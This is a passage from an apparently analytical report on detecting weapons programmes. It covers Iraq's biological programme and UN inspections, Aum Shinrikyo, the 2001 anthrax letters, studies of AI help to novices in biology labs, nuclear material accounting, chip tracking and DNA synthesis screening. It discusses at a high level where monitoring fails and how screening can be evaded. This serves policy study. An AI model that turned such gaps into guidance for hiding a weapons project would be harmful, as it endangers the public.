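According to an American intelligence estimate quoted in *The Nature and Amounts of Iraq's Stored BW Material Remain Unresolved*, the evidence about growth media led to this admission. UNMOVIC also says that Iraq gave way under pressure from inspectors investigating the media. Iraq had a political reason as well. In May its deputy prime minister, Tariq Aziz, had offered to settle the biological question in late June if there was a good prospect of an end to sanctions, according to UNSCOM's *Report of the Secretary-General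 on the status of the implementation* (1995). Iraq probably gave up its denial because the evidence had made it useless, and timed the admission in the hope of relief from sanctions.

Knowing how much growth media was missing could also help Iraq lie more convincingly. UNSCOM strongly suspected that Iraq had adjusted the production figures in the fuller account it prepared later in July to use up the missing tonnes. UNSCOM also could not tell from the balance where else Iraq had worked or what it had done with the agents. In August, after Hussein Kamel, who had overseen the programme, fled to Jordan, Iraq finally admitted using Al Dawrah and Al Fudaliyah and filling more than 150 bombs and 25 missile warheads.

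### Tanks too small for animal feed

Al Hakam's fermenters did not fit its cover story either. Animal feed is cheap, so a factory has to make a lot of it to be worth running. In the 1980s the British company ICI grew bacteria for feed at Billingham in a fermenter of about 1,500 cubic metres. Iraq claimed that Al Hakam was to be one of the largest plants of this kind in the world, but the biggest working fermenters there held less than two cubic metres. Many had come from the veterinary laboratory. Tanks of that size are more useful for making vaccines, which are valuable in small amounts. Iraq later installed a 5-cubic-metre fermenter to make a pesticide from bacteria, but it still lacked a motor and other parts. Iraq also planned a 50-cubic-metre fermenter for feed, about a thirtieth the size of ICI's.

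Production records that inspectors obtained in late 1994 made the story even harder to believe. Over about two years, Al Hakam had made some 20 tonnes of feed by drying waste yeast from breweries, which did not require fermenters, and only about 150 kilograms in its own fermenters. Iraq blamed a shortage of spare parts, which is plausible because it was under sanctions. A company might also build small tanks to test a process before investing in large ones. The fermenters were therefore a reason for doubt, but weaker evidence than the growth media.

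Iraq had fitted costly air filters to a building that it said housed animals for feeding trials. UNSCOM pointed out that such filters would make sense if the animals were for experiments with infectious agents. A supplier said Iraq had ordered similar filters for a laboratory building, which Iraq denied. When inspectors asked for the laboratory building's ventilation plan, Iraq said that page was lost.

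### What it took to find out

The growth-media balance worked because inspectors could compare what Iraq had bought with what it still had and what its hospitals needed. They had to enter Iraqi warehouses to measure the stocks, and they could not rely on Iraq's own records. Foreign governments helped by providing missing information from suppliers. According to UNSCOM's *Ninth report of the Executive Chairman of the Special Commission* (1995), governments were still sending documents that strengthened the case in the months before Iraq's admission.

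The Security Council gave UNSCOM's inspectors the right to go anywhere in Iraq at any time and to inspect anything they considered relevant. Few inspectors have had such powers, and UNMOVIC thinks future inspectors are unlikely to get them. Even so, Iraq first denied having a biological weapons programme in April 1991 and didn't admit to it until more than four years later. By the end of 1995, UNSCOM's work on all types of weapons had cost $100 million, not counting the staff, aircraft and equipment that governments provided.

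It took so long partly because inspectors had started from what Iraq told them. UNSCOM's *Letter dated 27 January 1999 from the Permanent Representatives* (1999) says that Iraq had "very substantially misled" them for those four years, and that they had generally reached their early favourable findings by taking its declarations at face value. The growth-media investigation succeeded because it tested a declaration against purchases that Iraq could not undo.

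Once inspectors knew how easily a civilian plant could make weapons agents, they had to watch many more places. By October 1995 they were monitoring 79 biological sites, of which only five had played a significant part in the weapons programme. The rest included 35 universities and research centres and 13 breweries, distilleries and dairies. The monitoring team had made more than 150 visits in the previous six months, and cameras covered three sites, including Al Hakam. Iraq demolished Al Hakam under UN supervision in 1996, and later searches found no sign that Iraq had restarted the programme after 1991.

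This method would probably not have exposed Biopreparat, even if the Soviet Union had let inspectors in. Iraq's hospitals needed so little growth medium that they could not plausibly have used 39 tonnes. The Soviet Union had a huge civilian industry that grew microbes for feed and medicines, so a weapons programme's purchases could have gone unnoticed among that industry's ordinary supplies.

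## Biological work on the scale of one laboratory

Iraq's biological weapons programme had only 10 staff in 1985, but Iraq later built a factory in the desert to make agents in bulk. Whether a dangerous biological project needs a factory depends on the kind of harm it is meant to do.

### Three scales of harm

A small amount of a dangerous agent can infect or poison a few people. Making it may take only one trained person with access to an existing laboratory.

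A weapon meant to cause many casualties is a much larger undertaking. Anthrax, for example, does not normally spread from person to person, so an attacker has to expose every victim directly. The makers need a large stock that survives storage and reaches people in a form that still infects them. States built production plants and test ranges to solve these problems, and Iraq's purchases for one such plant revealed its existence.

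Starting an epidemic doesn't require a large stock of a pathogen, because each patient can infect others. The most harmful of the three projects could therefore need the least material. The limit is access to a pathogen that both spreads well and causes serious disease, which is one reason companies that make synthetic DNA screen their orders.

Health agencies sort microbes into risk groups by how severely they harm an infected person and how easily they spread. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* (Garbuglia, Zulian and colleagues, 2026) describes Risk Group 3 as a high risk to an infected person but a low risk to the community, and Risk Group 4 as a high risk to both. The groups are only a rough guide. Agencies usually put the SARS virus in Group 3, although it caused an international epidemic in 2003.

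Accidents also show the difference. Garbuglia and colleagues list six documented escapes of the SARS virus from laboratories in Singapore, Taiwan and China. One infected worker was enough to carry the virus outside. The paper also describes a 2019 outbreak of brucellosis, a bacterial disease, in the Chinese city of Lanzhou. Expired disinfectant had let bacteria escape into the air, and by November 2020 health officials had counted 10,528 cases. Brucellosis rarely spreads between people, so nearly all the patients must have caught it from the release.

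### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, seemed to have what a small biological programme needs. It had thousands of members, some of them trained scientists, as well as its own buildings and assets reportedly worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Bleek, in *CNS Issue Brief*, calls its programme the most extensive uncovered outside a government.

The cult Aum Shinrikyo set up its first weapons laboratory in 1990. That year it released what it thought was botulinum toxin at several places, including near Japan's parliament, and nobody noticed, according to The Strategist's *Aum Shinrikyo’s legacy of toxic terror*. In 1993 it released anthrax bacteria over a neighbourhood in Tokyo. Residents complained of a foul smell and a strange residue, but no one was hurt.

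These failures have several explanations. The Strategist attributes the harmless toxin to crude production methods. Years after the 1993 release, laboratory analysis of a stored sample showed that the cult had used a vaccine strain, which is harmless to people. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary who led a study of the cult, said in CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) that growing bacteria takes a "hands-on feel", whereas a trained chemist can follow a recipe. The cult's chief biologist, Seiichi Endo, had studied viruses rather than bacteria. Its chemists did better, and in March 1995 the cult killed more than a dozen people on the Tokyo subway with the nerve agent sarin.

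These explanations rest largely on what members said long afterwards. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012) drew on interviews with insiders, some of them on death row. NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* notes that the biological work has received far less attention than the chemical attacks, presumably in part because so little is known about it.

The police had reasons to suspect the cult long before 1995. A lawyer who was preparing a case against it disappeared with his wife and baby son in 1989, and a cult badge turned up in their flat. Accounts of the case usually say the police were slow to act because officials were wary of interfering with a registered religion and because the work was divided among separate regional forces. When health officials went to the Tokyo building in 1993, the cult refused to let them in. The police had little to investigate from the biological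 attacks, because the attacks had made nobody ill.

Chemical traces did more to expose the cult. In late 1994 investigators found sarin residue near its main compound. They were planning a large raid when the cult attacked the subway, and they raided the compound two days later. By then the biological programme was about five years old, and Bleek points out that repeated failures had not discouraged the cult. If the cult had learned from its mistakes, a more patient police force would not have helped much.

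### The anthrax letters of 2001

In the autumn of 2001 somebody posted at least four letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and senators. Between 4 October and 20 November, 22 people developed anthrax and five of them died, according to the National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011). The investigation began as a public health one, and the FBI took over when officials suspected a deliberate attack, so the first clear evidence of the project was the illness it caused.

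Over the next seven years, the FBI's task force spent more than 600,000 hours on the case and interviewed thousands of witnesses on six continents, according to KUNC's *FBI Faulted for Overstating Science in Anthrax Case* (2011). Those hours equal a year of full-time work by about 300 people. For part of that time the task force pursued the wrong scientist, and the government later paid him several million dollars to settle a lawsuit.

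The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the US Army's medical research institute at Fort Detrick, Maryland, had acted alone. Ivins killed himself in July 2008, before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the evidence. The Justice Department closed the case in February 2010.

In 2008 the FBI asked the National Research Council, part of the US National Academies, to review the science behind the investigation. Its committee found that the scientific evidence alone was not enough to reach a definite conclusion about where the spores came from. Genetic comparisons were consistent with the FBI's view that the spores came from a flask in Ivins's charge, but did not prove it. The committee was not asked to judge the FBI's other evidence, such as records of Ivins's late hours in the laboratory, so its finding weakens the scientific part of the case but does not clear him.

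If the FBI was right, the project produced almost no visible signs of its own. The government had already paid for the building, the equipment and the training, and Ivins had permission to work with anthrax. A monitor looking for an undeclared facility would have found nothing. Ivins also had the expertise that Aum lacked, but the letters were an attack on the smallest of the three scales, so they are weak evidence that one person could make a weapon to use against thousands.

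### Skill learned at the bench

Tacit knowledge is skill that people find hard to write down and usually learn by practice, often beside someone who has it. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) distinguishes three kinds: expert judgement that people could write down but rarely do, muscle memory, and knowledge divided among the members of a team.

Tacit knowledge is hard to monitor because neither having it nor lacking it leaves a physical trace. A skilled team and an incompetent one can buy the same incubators and rent the same rooms. An inspector who walked through Aum's laboratory in 1993 would have had good reason to be alarmed, although the cult was producing nothing that worked. Purchase records also don't show when a struggling group finally gets an experiment right.

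Jia and colleagues at SecureBio, an American non-profit that tries to prevent biological attacks, think people rely too much on this barrier. They estimate that a beginner can learn manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, but needs years to learn to diagnose an unfamiliar failure. They point out that American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and that some teenagers have grown gene-edited bacteria at home. They argue that the simplest routes to misuse need only the basic skills.

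That last claim is the main point of dispute. Michael Imperiale, a virologist at the University of Michigan, says in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that making a dangerous agent takes more than putting genetic material into cells and hoping for a virus. According to the same article, working out why an experiment failed is an essential skill that nobody can learn from a textbook alone. Aum's experience supports this view, since the cult had years to practise. But it was one badly run group, and a person with a biology degree would start well ahead of it. Someone who could send the work to a remote laboratory might also need less skill.

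### A trial of AI help for beginners

AI models might supply some of the missing skill by answering questions as a teacher would. OpenAI's o3 model beat 94% of expert virologists on written questions about troubleshooting in the experts' own specialities, according to METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as novices with only the internet. The models alone often did better than the novices using them.

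In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether this help carried over to a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. All of them could use the internet, and 77 chosen at random could also use leading AI models with the developers' safety filters off. Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on separate tasks that together resemble the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. They used a harmless virus of a kind common in gene therapy. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

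Only four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, a difference well within what chance would produce. The AI group did better at growing cells (68.8% succeeded, against 55.3%), though that difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. AI users also got further through the tasks on average, even when they didn't finish. Both groups still rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

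Too few people finished for the trial to settle the question. Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the actual rates, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They later pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. So the models of that summer may have helped novices somewhat, but they probably did not make them three times as successful.

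The participants also had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to combine the tasks into one project. The success rates are therefore weak evidence of how many people could carry out a real project from the beginning. Such a project would have to obtain its own equipment and materials, which a supplier might notice.

The models are now more than a year old, and nobody appears to have published a similar trial with 2026 models. The most informative later work is *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a reanalysis by SecureBio and RAND, an American research organisation. It covers the AI group's conversations and notebooks from one task, in which participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a supplied set before joining them.

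Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 of the 56 participants whom the original study had counted as choosing correctly used the right pieces and a suitable method. Many of the 56 had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Twelve participants completed the task, which is 41% of the 29 but only 21% of the 56. The lower rate had suggested that most of the 56 failed because of poor hand skills. The 29 may have been more capable than the rest, so the others might not have done as well with better advice.

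The AI models often gave wrong advice at this planning stage, but Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make those mistakes. This is a good reason to expect a new trial to find more benefit, but it doesn't measure how people would perform. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters the institute surveyed thought a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold benefit. This estimate is an informed judgement, and there are no past cases to check it against.

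Asking an AI model for advice could leave a record with the company that runs it. Using a downloaded model on a private computer would leave no such record, so outsiders would find it as hard to observe as the skill it replaces.

### How many laboratories there are

Laboratories that handle microbes work at one of four biosafety levels (BSL), which set out how to protect staff and the public. The lower the level, the poorer the counts of laboratories.

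| Type of laboratory | Best available world count |
|---|---|
| Maximum containment (BSL-4) | Between 43 and 110 |
| High containment (BSL-3) | About 3,500, in 149 countries |
| Moderate-risk microbes (BSL-2) | No reliable count |
| Ordinary molecular biology, mostly BSL-1 and BSL-2 | No reliable count |

Counts of maximum-containment laboratories vary by more than a factor of two. Garbuglia and colleagues cite 43 from the World Health Organization and 110 from a recent academic survey. King's College London's *Global BioLabs Report 2023* found 69, but included sites that were under construction or only planned. Different counting rules explain some of the disagreement. In 2008 the Federation of American Scientists listed 12 such laboratories in the United States, while the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending, reported five. The 12 included three under construction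 and two that nobody had confirmed, and excluding those leaves seven.

These laboratories are also small. Half of the 44 for which King's College London found floor areas were under 200 square metres, according to its *Fifty-nine labs around world handle the deadliest pathogens*. That is less than half the area of the 1,000-centrifuge plant in Habib's model. About three-quarters of those in operation are in cities, where one more laboratory would hardly attract attention.

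The count of high-containment laboratories is 3,515, of which 47% are in the United States. The American share may partly reflect better records, because there is no world registry. CSET's *Mapping Biosafety Level 3 Laboratories by Publications* had to find these laboratories by searching scientific papers, which would miss any that did not publish. Even in the United States, some are not registered with the government.

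Below that level the numbers are guesswork. Bickell, in *Behind the Biohazard Sign*, a personal blog, suggests that BSL-2 is probably the largest category but says that data are very hard to find. A 1949 survey of laboratory infections went to about 5,000 hospital, university, veterinary and industrial laboratories. Biology has grown enormously since then, so the number of laboratories today must be many times higher, even without counting those in schools and homes.

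Lower containment levels matter because a secret project may ignore safety rules. Containment protects staff and neighbours, but Iraq accepted risks to its staff, which misled inspectors about Al Hakam. A monitor who watched only the 3,500 or so high-containment laboratories would miss a reckless group working in an ordinary one. The monitor might also miss an authorised scientist who misused a high-containment laboratory, since the government already knew the laboratory at Fort Detrick well.

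## Materials and equipment a project cannot do without

Monitors who cannot find a hidden site may still be able to watch the materials or equipment its owners must obtain. The best things to watch are chokepoints. An item is a chokepoint if every known route to the weapon needs it, few suppliers can make it, substitutes for it are poor, and monitors can count or trace it.

An item can be worth controlling even if a project can do without it. Iraq, for example, tried to enrich uranium with magnets instead of centrifuges. Controls on centrifuge parts can push a state towards methods that need more power and larger buildings, but a state that buys no centrifuge parts may still have a weapons programme.

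### Fissile material

Fissile material passes the first three tests clearly and the fourth with some difficulty. Every nuclear bomb needs it, and making it takes an enrichment plant, or a reactor and a plant to process the spent fuel. There are few alternatives to enriched uranium and plutonium. The IAEA also sets a limit for uranium-233, which reactors can make from thorium, and it checks whether states are separating neptunium or americium, which might also work in a bomb.

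The agency plans its inspections around the significant quantity, roughly the amount from which it cannot rule out that somebody could make a bomb. For highly enriched uranium, this is 25 kilograms of the uranium-235 inside the material, so a state with 90% uranium would need about 28 kilograms in all. The table combines the agency's quantities and conversion times with the detection goals in Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*

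| Material | Significant quantity | Time to turn it into metal bomb parts | Goal for detecting a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds | One month |
| Uranium enriched to 20% or more | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds | One month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

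The conversion times assume that the state has already built and tested everything else it needs. The agency may allow more time to detect a loss in countries where it has found no sign of undeclared work.

*The IAEA's “Significant Quantity”* (Moore, 2025) says that people often mistake the significant quantity for the least material that could make a bomb. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms for plutonium, half the IAEA's figure, because it makes different assumptions about who might be building the bomb. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, has proposed cutting the figures for both plutonium and highly enriched uranium to about an eighth, according to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*. Moore points out that halving the plutonium figure would mean inspecting about twice as often, and the agency is already short of money,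 so the present figures are partly a compromise over cost.

### Measuring what is missing

Inspectors can count sealed fuel assemblies one by one, and none should be missing. But a plant that handles powders, liquids or gases has to measure its material, and no measurement is exact. The operator takes stock at intervals and calculates the "material unaccounted for":

MUF = (P_B + X − Y) − P_E

P_B is the stock at the beginning, X is what the plant received or produced, Y is what it shipped or discarded, and P_E is the stock measured at the end. If a plant started with 100 kilograms, received 800 and shipped 780, it should have 120 left. If the operator finds 118, two kilograms are unaccounted for. The cause could be theft, a badly calibrated scale or powder stuck in a pipe.

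The IAEA expects an error of about 0.2% when an enrichment plant accounts for its uranium, and 1% when a plant that extracts plutonium accounts for its plutonium. At a large plant, 1% of the output is a lot of plutonium. The 1% figure dates from the 1970s, but the agency's 2022 glossary still lists it.

Marvin Miller, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, worked out the consequences in 1990 for Japan's Rokkasho plant, designed to process 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year. Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, explains the calculation. Suppose that inspectors will accept a false alarm in 5% of balances and want a 95% chance of noticing a real loss. The smallest loss they can rely on detecting is:

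E = 3.29 × σ × A

σ is the measurement error as a fraction, and A is the amount of plutonium that passes through the plant between stocktakings. The 3.29 is made up of two equal margins, one to limit false alarms and one to limit missed losses. With a 1% error and one stocktaking a year, Miller's answer was 246 kilograms, more than 30 significant quantities. If somebody took 8 kilograms, the alarm would go off only about 6% of the time, hardly more often than if nobody had taken anything.

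By the same formula, taking stock every month would reduce the smallest detectable loss to about 20 kilograms. That is still more than enough for a bomb, and a thief could take a little each month. The IAEA also uses seals and cameras, which can reveal a theft that doesn't show up in the accounts.

Plutonium accounts have shown large discrepancies. By 1994 about 69 kilograms of plutonium were unaccounted for at a fuel plant in Tokai, Japan, apparently because powder had stuck inside the equipment. The operator spent $100 million cleaning out and replacing the equipment, and in 1996 announced that the unaccounted-for amount was below 10 kilograms. In 2005 a British audit found 29.6 kilograms unaccounted for at Sellafield. The UK Atomic Energy Authority said there was no evidence of a real loss and that the amount was within international standards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Plant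 Can't Account for 66 Pounds of Plutonium*. The authority may well have been right, but a theft of one significant quantity could go undetected under standards that allow a discrepancy of nearly four.

Another case at Sellafield shows that plutonium accounts can reveal a real loss, though slowly. A broken pipe leaked liquid containing about 190 kilograms of plutonium. Lyman reports that the department that kept the accounts gave the first warning, but only after the leak had been growing for eight months.

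Measurement error matters much less at small plants. At a plant handling only 100 kilograms of plutonium a year, the same formula would give a smallest detectable loss of about 3 kilograms. Although a small plant is harder to find than a large one, it is therefore easier to audit if its owner has declared it and lets inspectors in. Without access, even exact accounts soon go out of date. Iran's safeguards agreement requires it to report where its nuclear material is after an attack, but it had not done so by November 2025, according to Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*.

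### Advanced chips

Nobody can now train a frontier AI model without a large number of advanced chips, and very few companies can make them. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns on silicon. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes almost all of the most advanced processors. It also dominates packaging, which joins a processor to its memory closely enough for data to move quickly between them. Only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States.

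Koopmanschap and Barten argue that this concentration makes it feasible to track every new chip from the factory to a monitored data centre. If tracking failed, governments could halt production, because there are few factories to close. They think nobody could now build a secret factory for frontier chips. A secret factory could become possible if simpler chips became good enough, but they expect it to be larger and easier to find than the computing cluster it supplied.

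Chips are also easier to account for than plutonium, because inspectors can count them, as they do fuel assemblies. If a data centre declared 10,000 chips and has only 9,990, measurement error cannot explain the missing ten.

Chips do less well on the third test. Koopmanschap and Barten consider only specialised AI chips and leave open whether a dangerous project could also use consumer graphics cards or ordinary processors. An agreement would have to list the chips it covered, and weaker, unlisted chips would become better substitutes as training came to need less computing.

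The millions of chips already sold are a more immediate problem. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes that inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. Governments could start this at once, but only at sites whose owners had declared them. Servers in known places could also check roughly where a chip is by timing its replies to their messages. Because no signal travels faster than light, a very quick reply shows that the chip is nearby. Each chip would sign its replies with a secret digital key, and anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

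A hidden stock of chips would lose value as the chips broke down and better ones came out, although better training methods would let its owners train more capable models every year for as long as the chips worked. A hidden stock of plutonium-239 would last much longer, because its half-life is about 24,000 years.

Chip smuggling is a problem because few companies make the chips but many can resell them. The chips that Epoch AI thinks smugglers took to China through 2025 are about 3% of the world's stock, but they could supply dozens of small hidden clusters. Koopmanschap and Barten note that diverting chips in transit is also easier for projects that need fewer of them.

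China's own production weakens the second test. Export controls keep ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines out of China, but the manufacturer SMIC makes AI chips for Huawei with older equipment. Each chip made in China reduces the control of governments that want to use the chokepoint to deny it computing power. Chinese production matters less if governments want to verify an agreement that China has joined, because inspectors could count chips at Chinese factories just as they would in Taiwan. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that export controls could make verification easier by concentrating chips in fewer countries, but they also give China a reason to build a supply chain that outsiders cannot control.

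In late 2026 the most advanced chip production was still concentrated enough for tracking to work, but no international agreement required tracking. Each year without such an agreement increases the number of chips that inspectors would later have to find.

### Why biology has no equivalent

A biological project might use a bacterium, a virus or a toxin, and these have no scarce ingredient in common. Many dangerous microbes live in soil, animals or patients, and hospitals, universities and breweries buy the equipment for growing microbes. Iraq's growth media exposed its programme only because the quantity was far more than the hospitals it was supposedly for could use, whereas a project in one room could order an ordinary amount.

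Material accounting is of little use for detecting biological weapons projects because living stocks grow. A bacterium that divided every half hour, with unlimited food and space, would have about 280 trillion descendants after a day. Inspectors therefore cannot tell from delivery records whether a freezer contains one tube or fifty grown from it. At a nuclear plant, the final stock cannot exceed what the plant started with, received or produced, and inspectors can usually estimate production from its operating records.

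### Screening synthetic DNA

Synthetic DNA is the closest thing biology has to a chokepoint. Laboratories send a genetic sequence to a company, which makes the DNA chemically and mails it back. Scientists made poliovirus this way in 2002. According to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026), private companies then began looking for ways to prevent misuse, and in the mid-2000s they developed screening software that suppliers could use voluntarily.

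A DNA supplier that screens orders compares each one with a database of known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a worrying match, it looks into the customer, their institution and what they want the DNA for. Gammack, a supplier, argues in *It’s Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that the government should make screening compulsory. Companies that screen bear the cost and sometimes turn down business, while those that don't may win the order. Gammack also warns that AI can redesign a sequence so that it no longer resembles anything in the database but still does the same harm.

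The United States first tied research money to nucleic acid synthesis screening in April 2024, through a framework described in ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. Scientists with federal life-science funding were to buy only from suppliers that screened. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, but they took 18 months. The Arms Control Association's *Regulatory Gaps in Benchtop Nucleic Acid Synthesis Create Biosecurity Vulnerabilities* criticized the order for leaving the status of the old rules uncertain.

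The White House issued the new policy, NSTM-6, on 5 November 2026, and it takes full effect in October 2027. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* calls the policy workable. Suppliers that want federally funded customers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units that make up DNA), using software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tested. They must also verify their customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding immediately and be barred from new funding for up to five years.

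The US rules on synthetic DNA do not apply to private laboratories, companies or individuals who take no federal money. Some suppliers may screen every customer for simplicity, but a supplier with only private customers has little reason to do so. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports further objections from American experts. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology thinks the 50-nucleotide minimum leaves a gap. Drew Endy of Stanford University welcomes the move from voluntary to verified screening, but doubts that NIST will have enough money to do its part.

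Congress could require every gene synthesis company to screen its orders and customers. Senator Tom Cotton introduced a bill in January 2026 that would have the Commerce Department impose this requirement, according to The National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). In November the Nuclear Threat Initiative was still urging Congress to merge the bill with a similar House bill and pass the result in 2027. Other governments are also working on rules, and Hopkins (2026) argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that foreign suppliers may adopt American standards to keep selling to American customers.

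Benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA inside the buyer's own laboratory, would let a customer bypass DNA suppliers. The new policy requires the machines it covers to block any job that approved screening software has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. Like the proposal for chips that report their location, the policy is weak on devices already sold. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that it covers only new machines. It encourages but does not require manufacturers to buy back or exchange old ones.

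Even universal screening of DNA orders would cover only one way of obtaining a pathogen. Gronvall notes that scientists can alter DNA in many ways without making it from scratch, and someone who finds a microbe in nature or takes one from a laboratory freezer doesn't need to order any DNA. Aum Shinrikyo obtained anthrax without buying synthetic DNA, and so did Bruce Ivins, if the FBI was right that he sent the anthrax letters of 2001. Screening is most useful for viruses that are almost impossible to obtain otherwise, such as smallpox, which no longer infects anyone and which only two laboratories, in the United States and Russia, officially keep.

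### Trained models can be copied

A serious objection to comparing AI with uranium is that chips are only the means of making a model. Once the model is trained, the danger lies in a file of weights, which is more like a pathogen than plutonium because anyone with a copy can make another at almost no cost.

Stealing 8 kilograms of plutonium leaves the stock 8 kilograms short, but copying an AI model's weights leaves the original untouched, so a material balance would not reveal the theft. Copying weights is even easier than growing a microbe, because the copy is exact and making it takes no laboratory skill.

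This objection is strongest for models that developers have already published, since nobody can recall every copy. It is weaker for unpublished models. Like smallpox, and unlike anthrax, they do not occur in nature and few people hold them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests using strong security to keep the weights inside a data centre and monitoring it closely. A thief would also need chips to run the model, and many of them to use it on a large scale.

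Guarding the existing copies of the smallpox virus or an AI model does not stop someone from making a new one. They could build the virus from synthetic DNA, although screening makes this harder, or train another model of similar ability. Controls on chips can prevent that training only while it still takes a large number of chips.

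## When weapons work looks the same as legitimate work

Inspectors who know where a site is may still be unable to tell what it is for. Two uses are partly indistinguishable when they need the same equipment but make different products, so an inspector with access to the product can tell them apart. They are completely indistinguishable when nothing measurable separates them, even in their products, and they differ only in the owner's intent. Civilian and military uranium enrichment are partly indistinguishable, while legitimate and weapons-related biological work are often completely so. AI training can fall into either category, depending on what the rules forbid.

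### Measuring what centrifuges make

The same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or bomb material, and a visitor who looked around the hall could not tell which. The gas in the pipes does differ. Uranium-235 emits gamma rays with an energy of about 186,000 electronvolts, some of which pass through the wall of a pipe to a detector outside. A high count could mean richer uranium or just more gas, so the instrument also needs the pressure and temperature, which determine how much gas is in the pipe:

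e = k × R × T/p

Here e is the share of uranium-235, R is the number of these gamma rays counted each second, T is the absolute temperature and p is the pressure. Inspectors find the constant k by testing the instrument on gas of known enrichment. At constant temperature and pressure, a change from 4% to 60% uranium-235 raises the count fifteenfold. Uranium stuck to the pipe wall adds to the count, so the instrument must correct for it. The IAEA began using a monitor of this kind at Natanz in January 2016. Inspectors can also send gas samples to a laboratory, which is slower but more precise.

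Enrichment is measured as a percentage, so negotiators can set a limit on it. The 2015 nuclear agreement capped Iran's enrichment at 3.67%, and anything above that was a breach whatever Iran intended. But the enrichment level alone doesn't show what the uranium is for. American and British submarines run on highly enriched uranium, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty lets members make it under inspection.

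### Vaccines, pesticides and defensive research

The Biological Weapons Convention has no such number. It relies on Article I's test of purpose, which CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) calls the "general purpose criterion". This lets the treaty cover pathogens nobody has discovered yet, but inspectors have to judge purposes.

Some kinds of lawful work are easier to tell apart from weapons work than others. A vaccine maker grows a microbe and then usually kills it, weakens it or extracts a harmless part, so the finished product differs from a weapon even though the tanks are the same. One common pesticide consists of bacteria closely related to those that cause anthrax. Similar machines can grow and dry both species, but a laboratory with a sample can tell them apart.

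Defensive research is the hardest kind of legitimate work to tell apart from weapons work. Scientists testing a vaccine may need the live, dangerous microbe and may have to expose animals to it through the air, as a weapons developer would. In September 2001 the *New York Times* reported that American agencies had built a small germ plant in Nevada from commercial equipment and had copied a Soviet biological bomblet. The government said it was studying threats and had used only harmless microbes. That may well be true, but American officials would probably not have accepted the same explanation from a rival.

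Even unlimited access may not show whether research is meant for weapons. The Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team that searched Iraq for weapons after the 2003 invasion, visited a medical research centre that was developing tests for brucellosis and held the bacteria that cause it. The group judged that the centre could have done weapons research, but found no sign that it had. A former scientist in Iraq's weapons programme told the group about studying the same disease at Al Hakam before the 1991 war and at Baghdad University afterwards, and said that the university thesis was not secret.

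### Clues that have helped

Most of the useful clues are details that do not fit the lawful explanation. The quantity of a material helps when its stated use has a natural limit, as it did when Iraq claimed to have bought 39 tonnes of growth media for hospitals. It would help much less at a large vaccine factory.

Containment equipment is suspicious in a plant that supposedly handles only harmless microbes. In 1990 Iraq tried to buy a dryer with extra biological containment, but the supplier never delivered it. But a vaccine plant could have good reasons to want such equipment, and a plant without it is not necessarily innocent.

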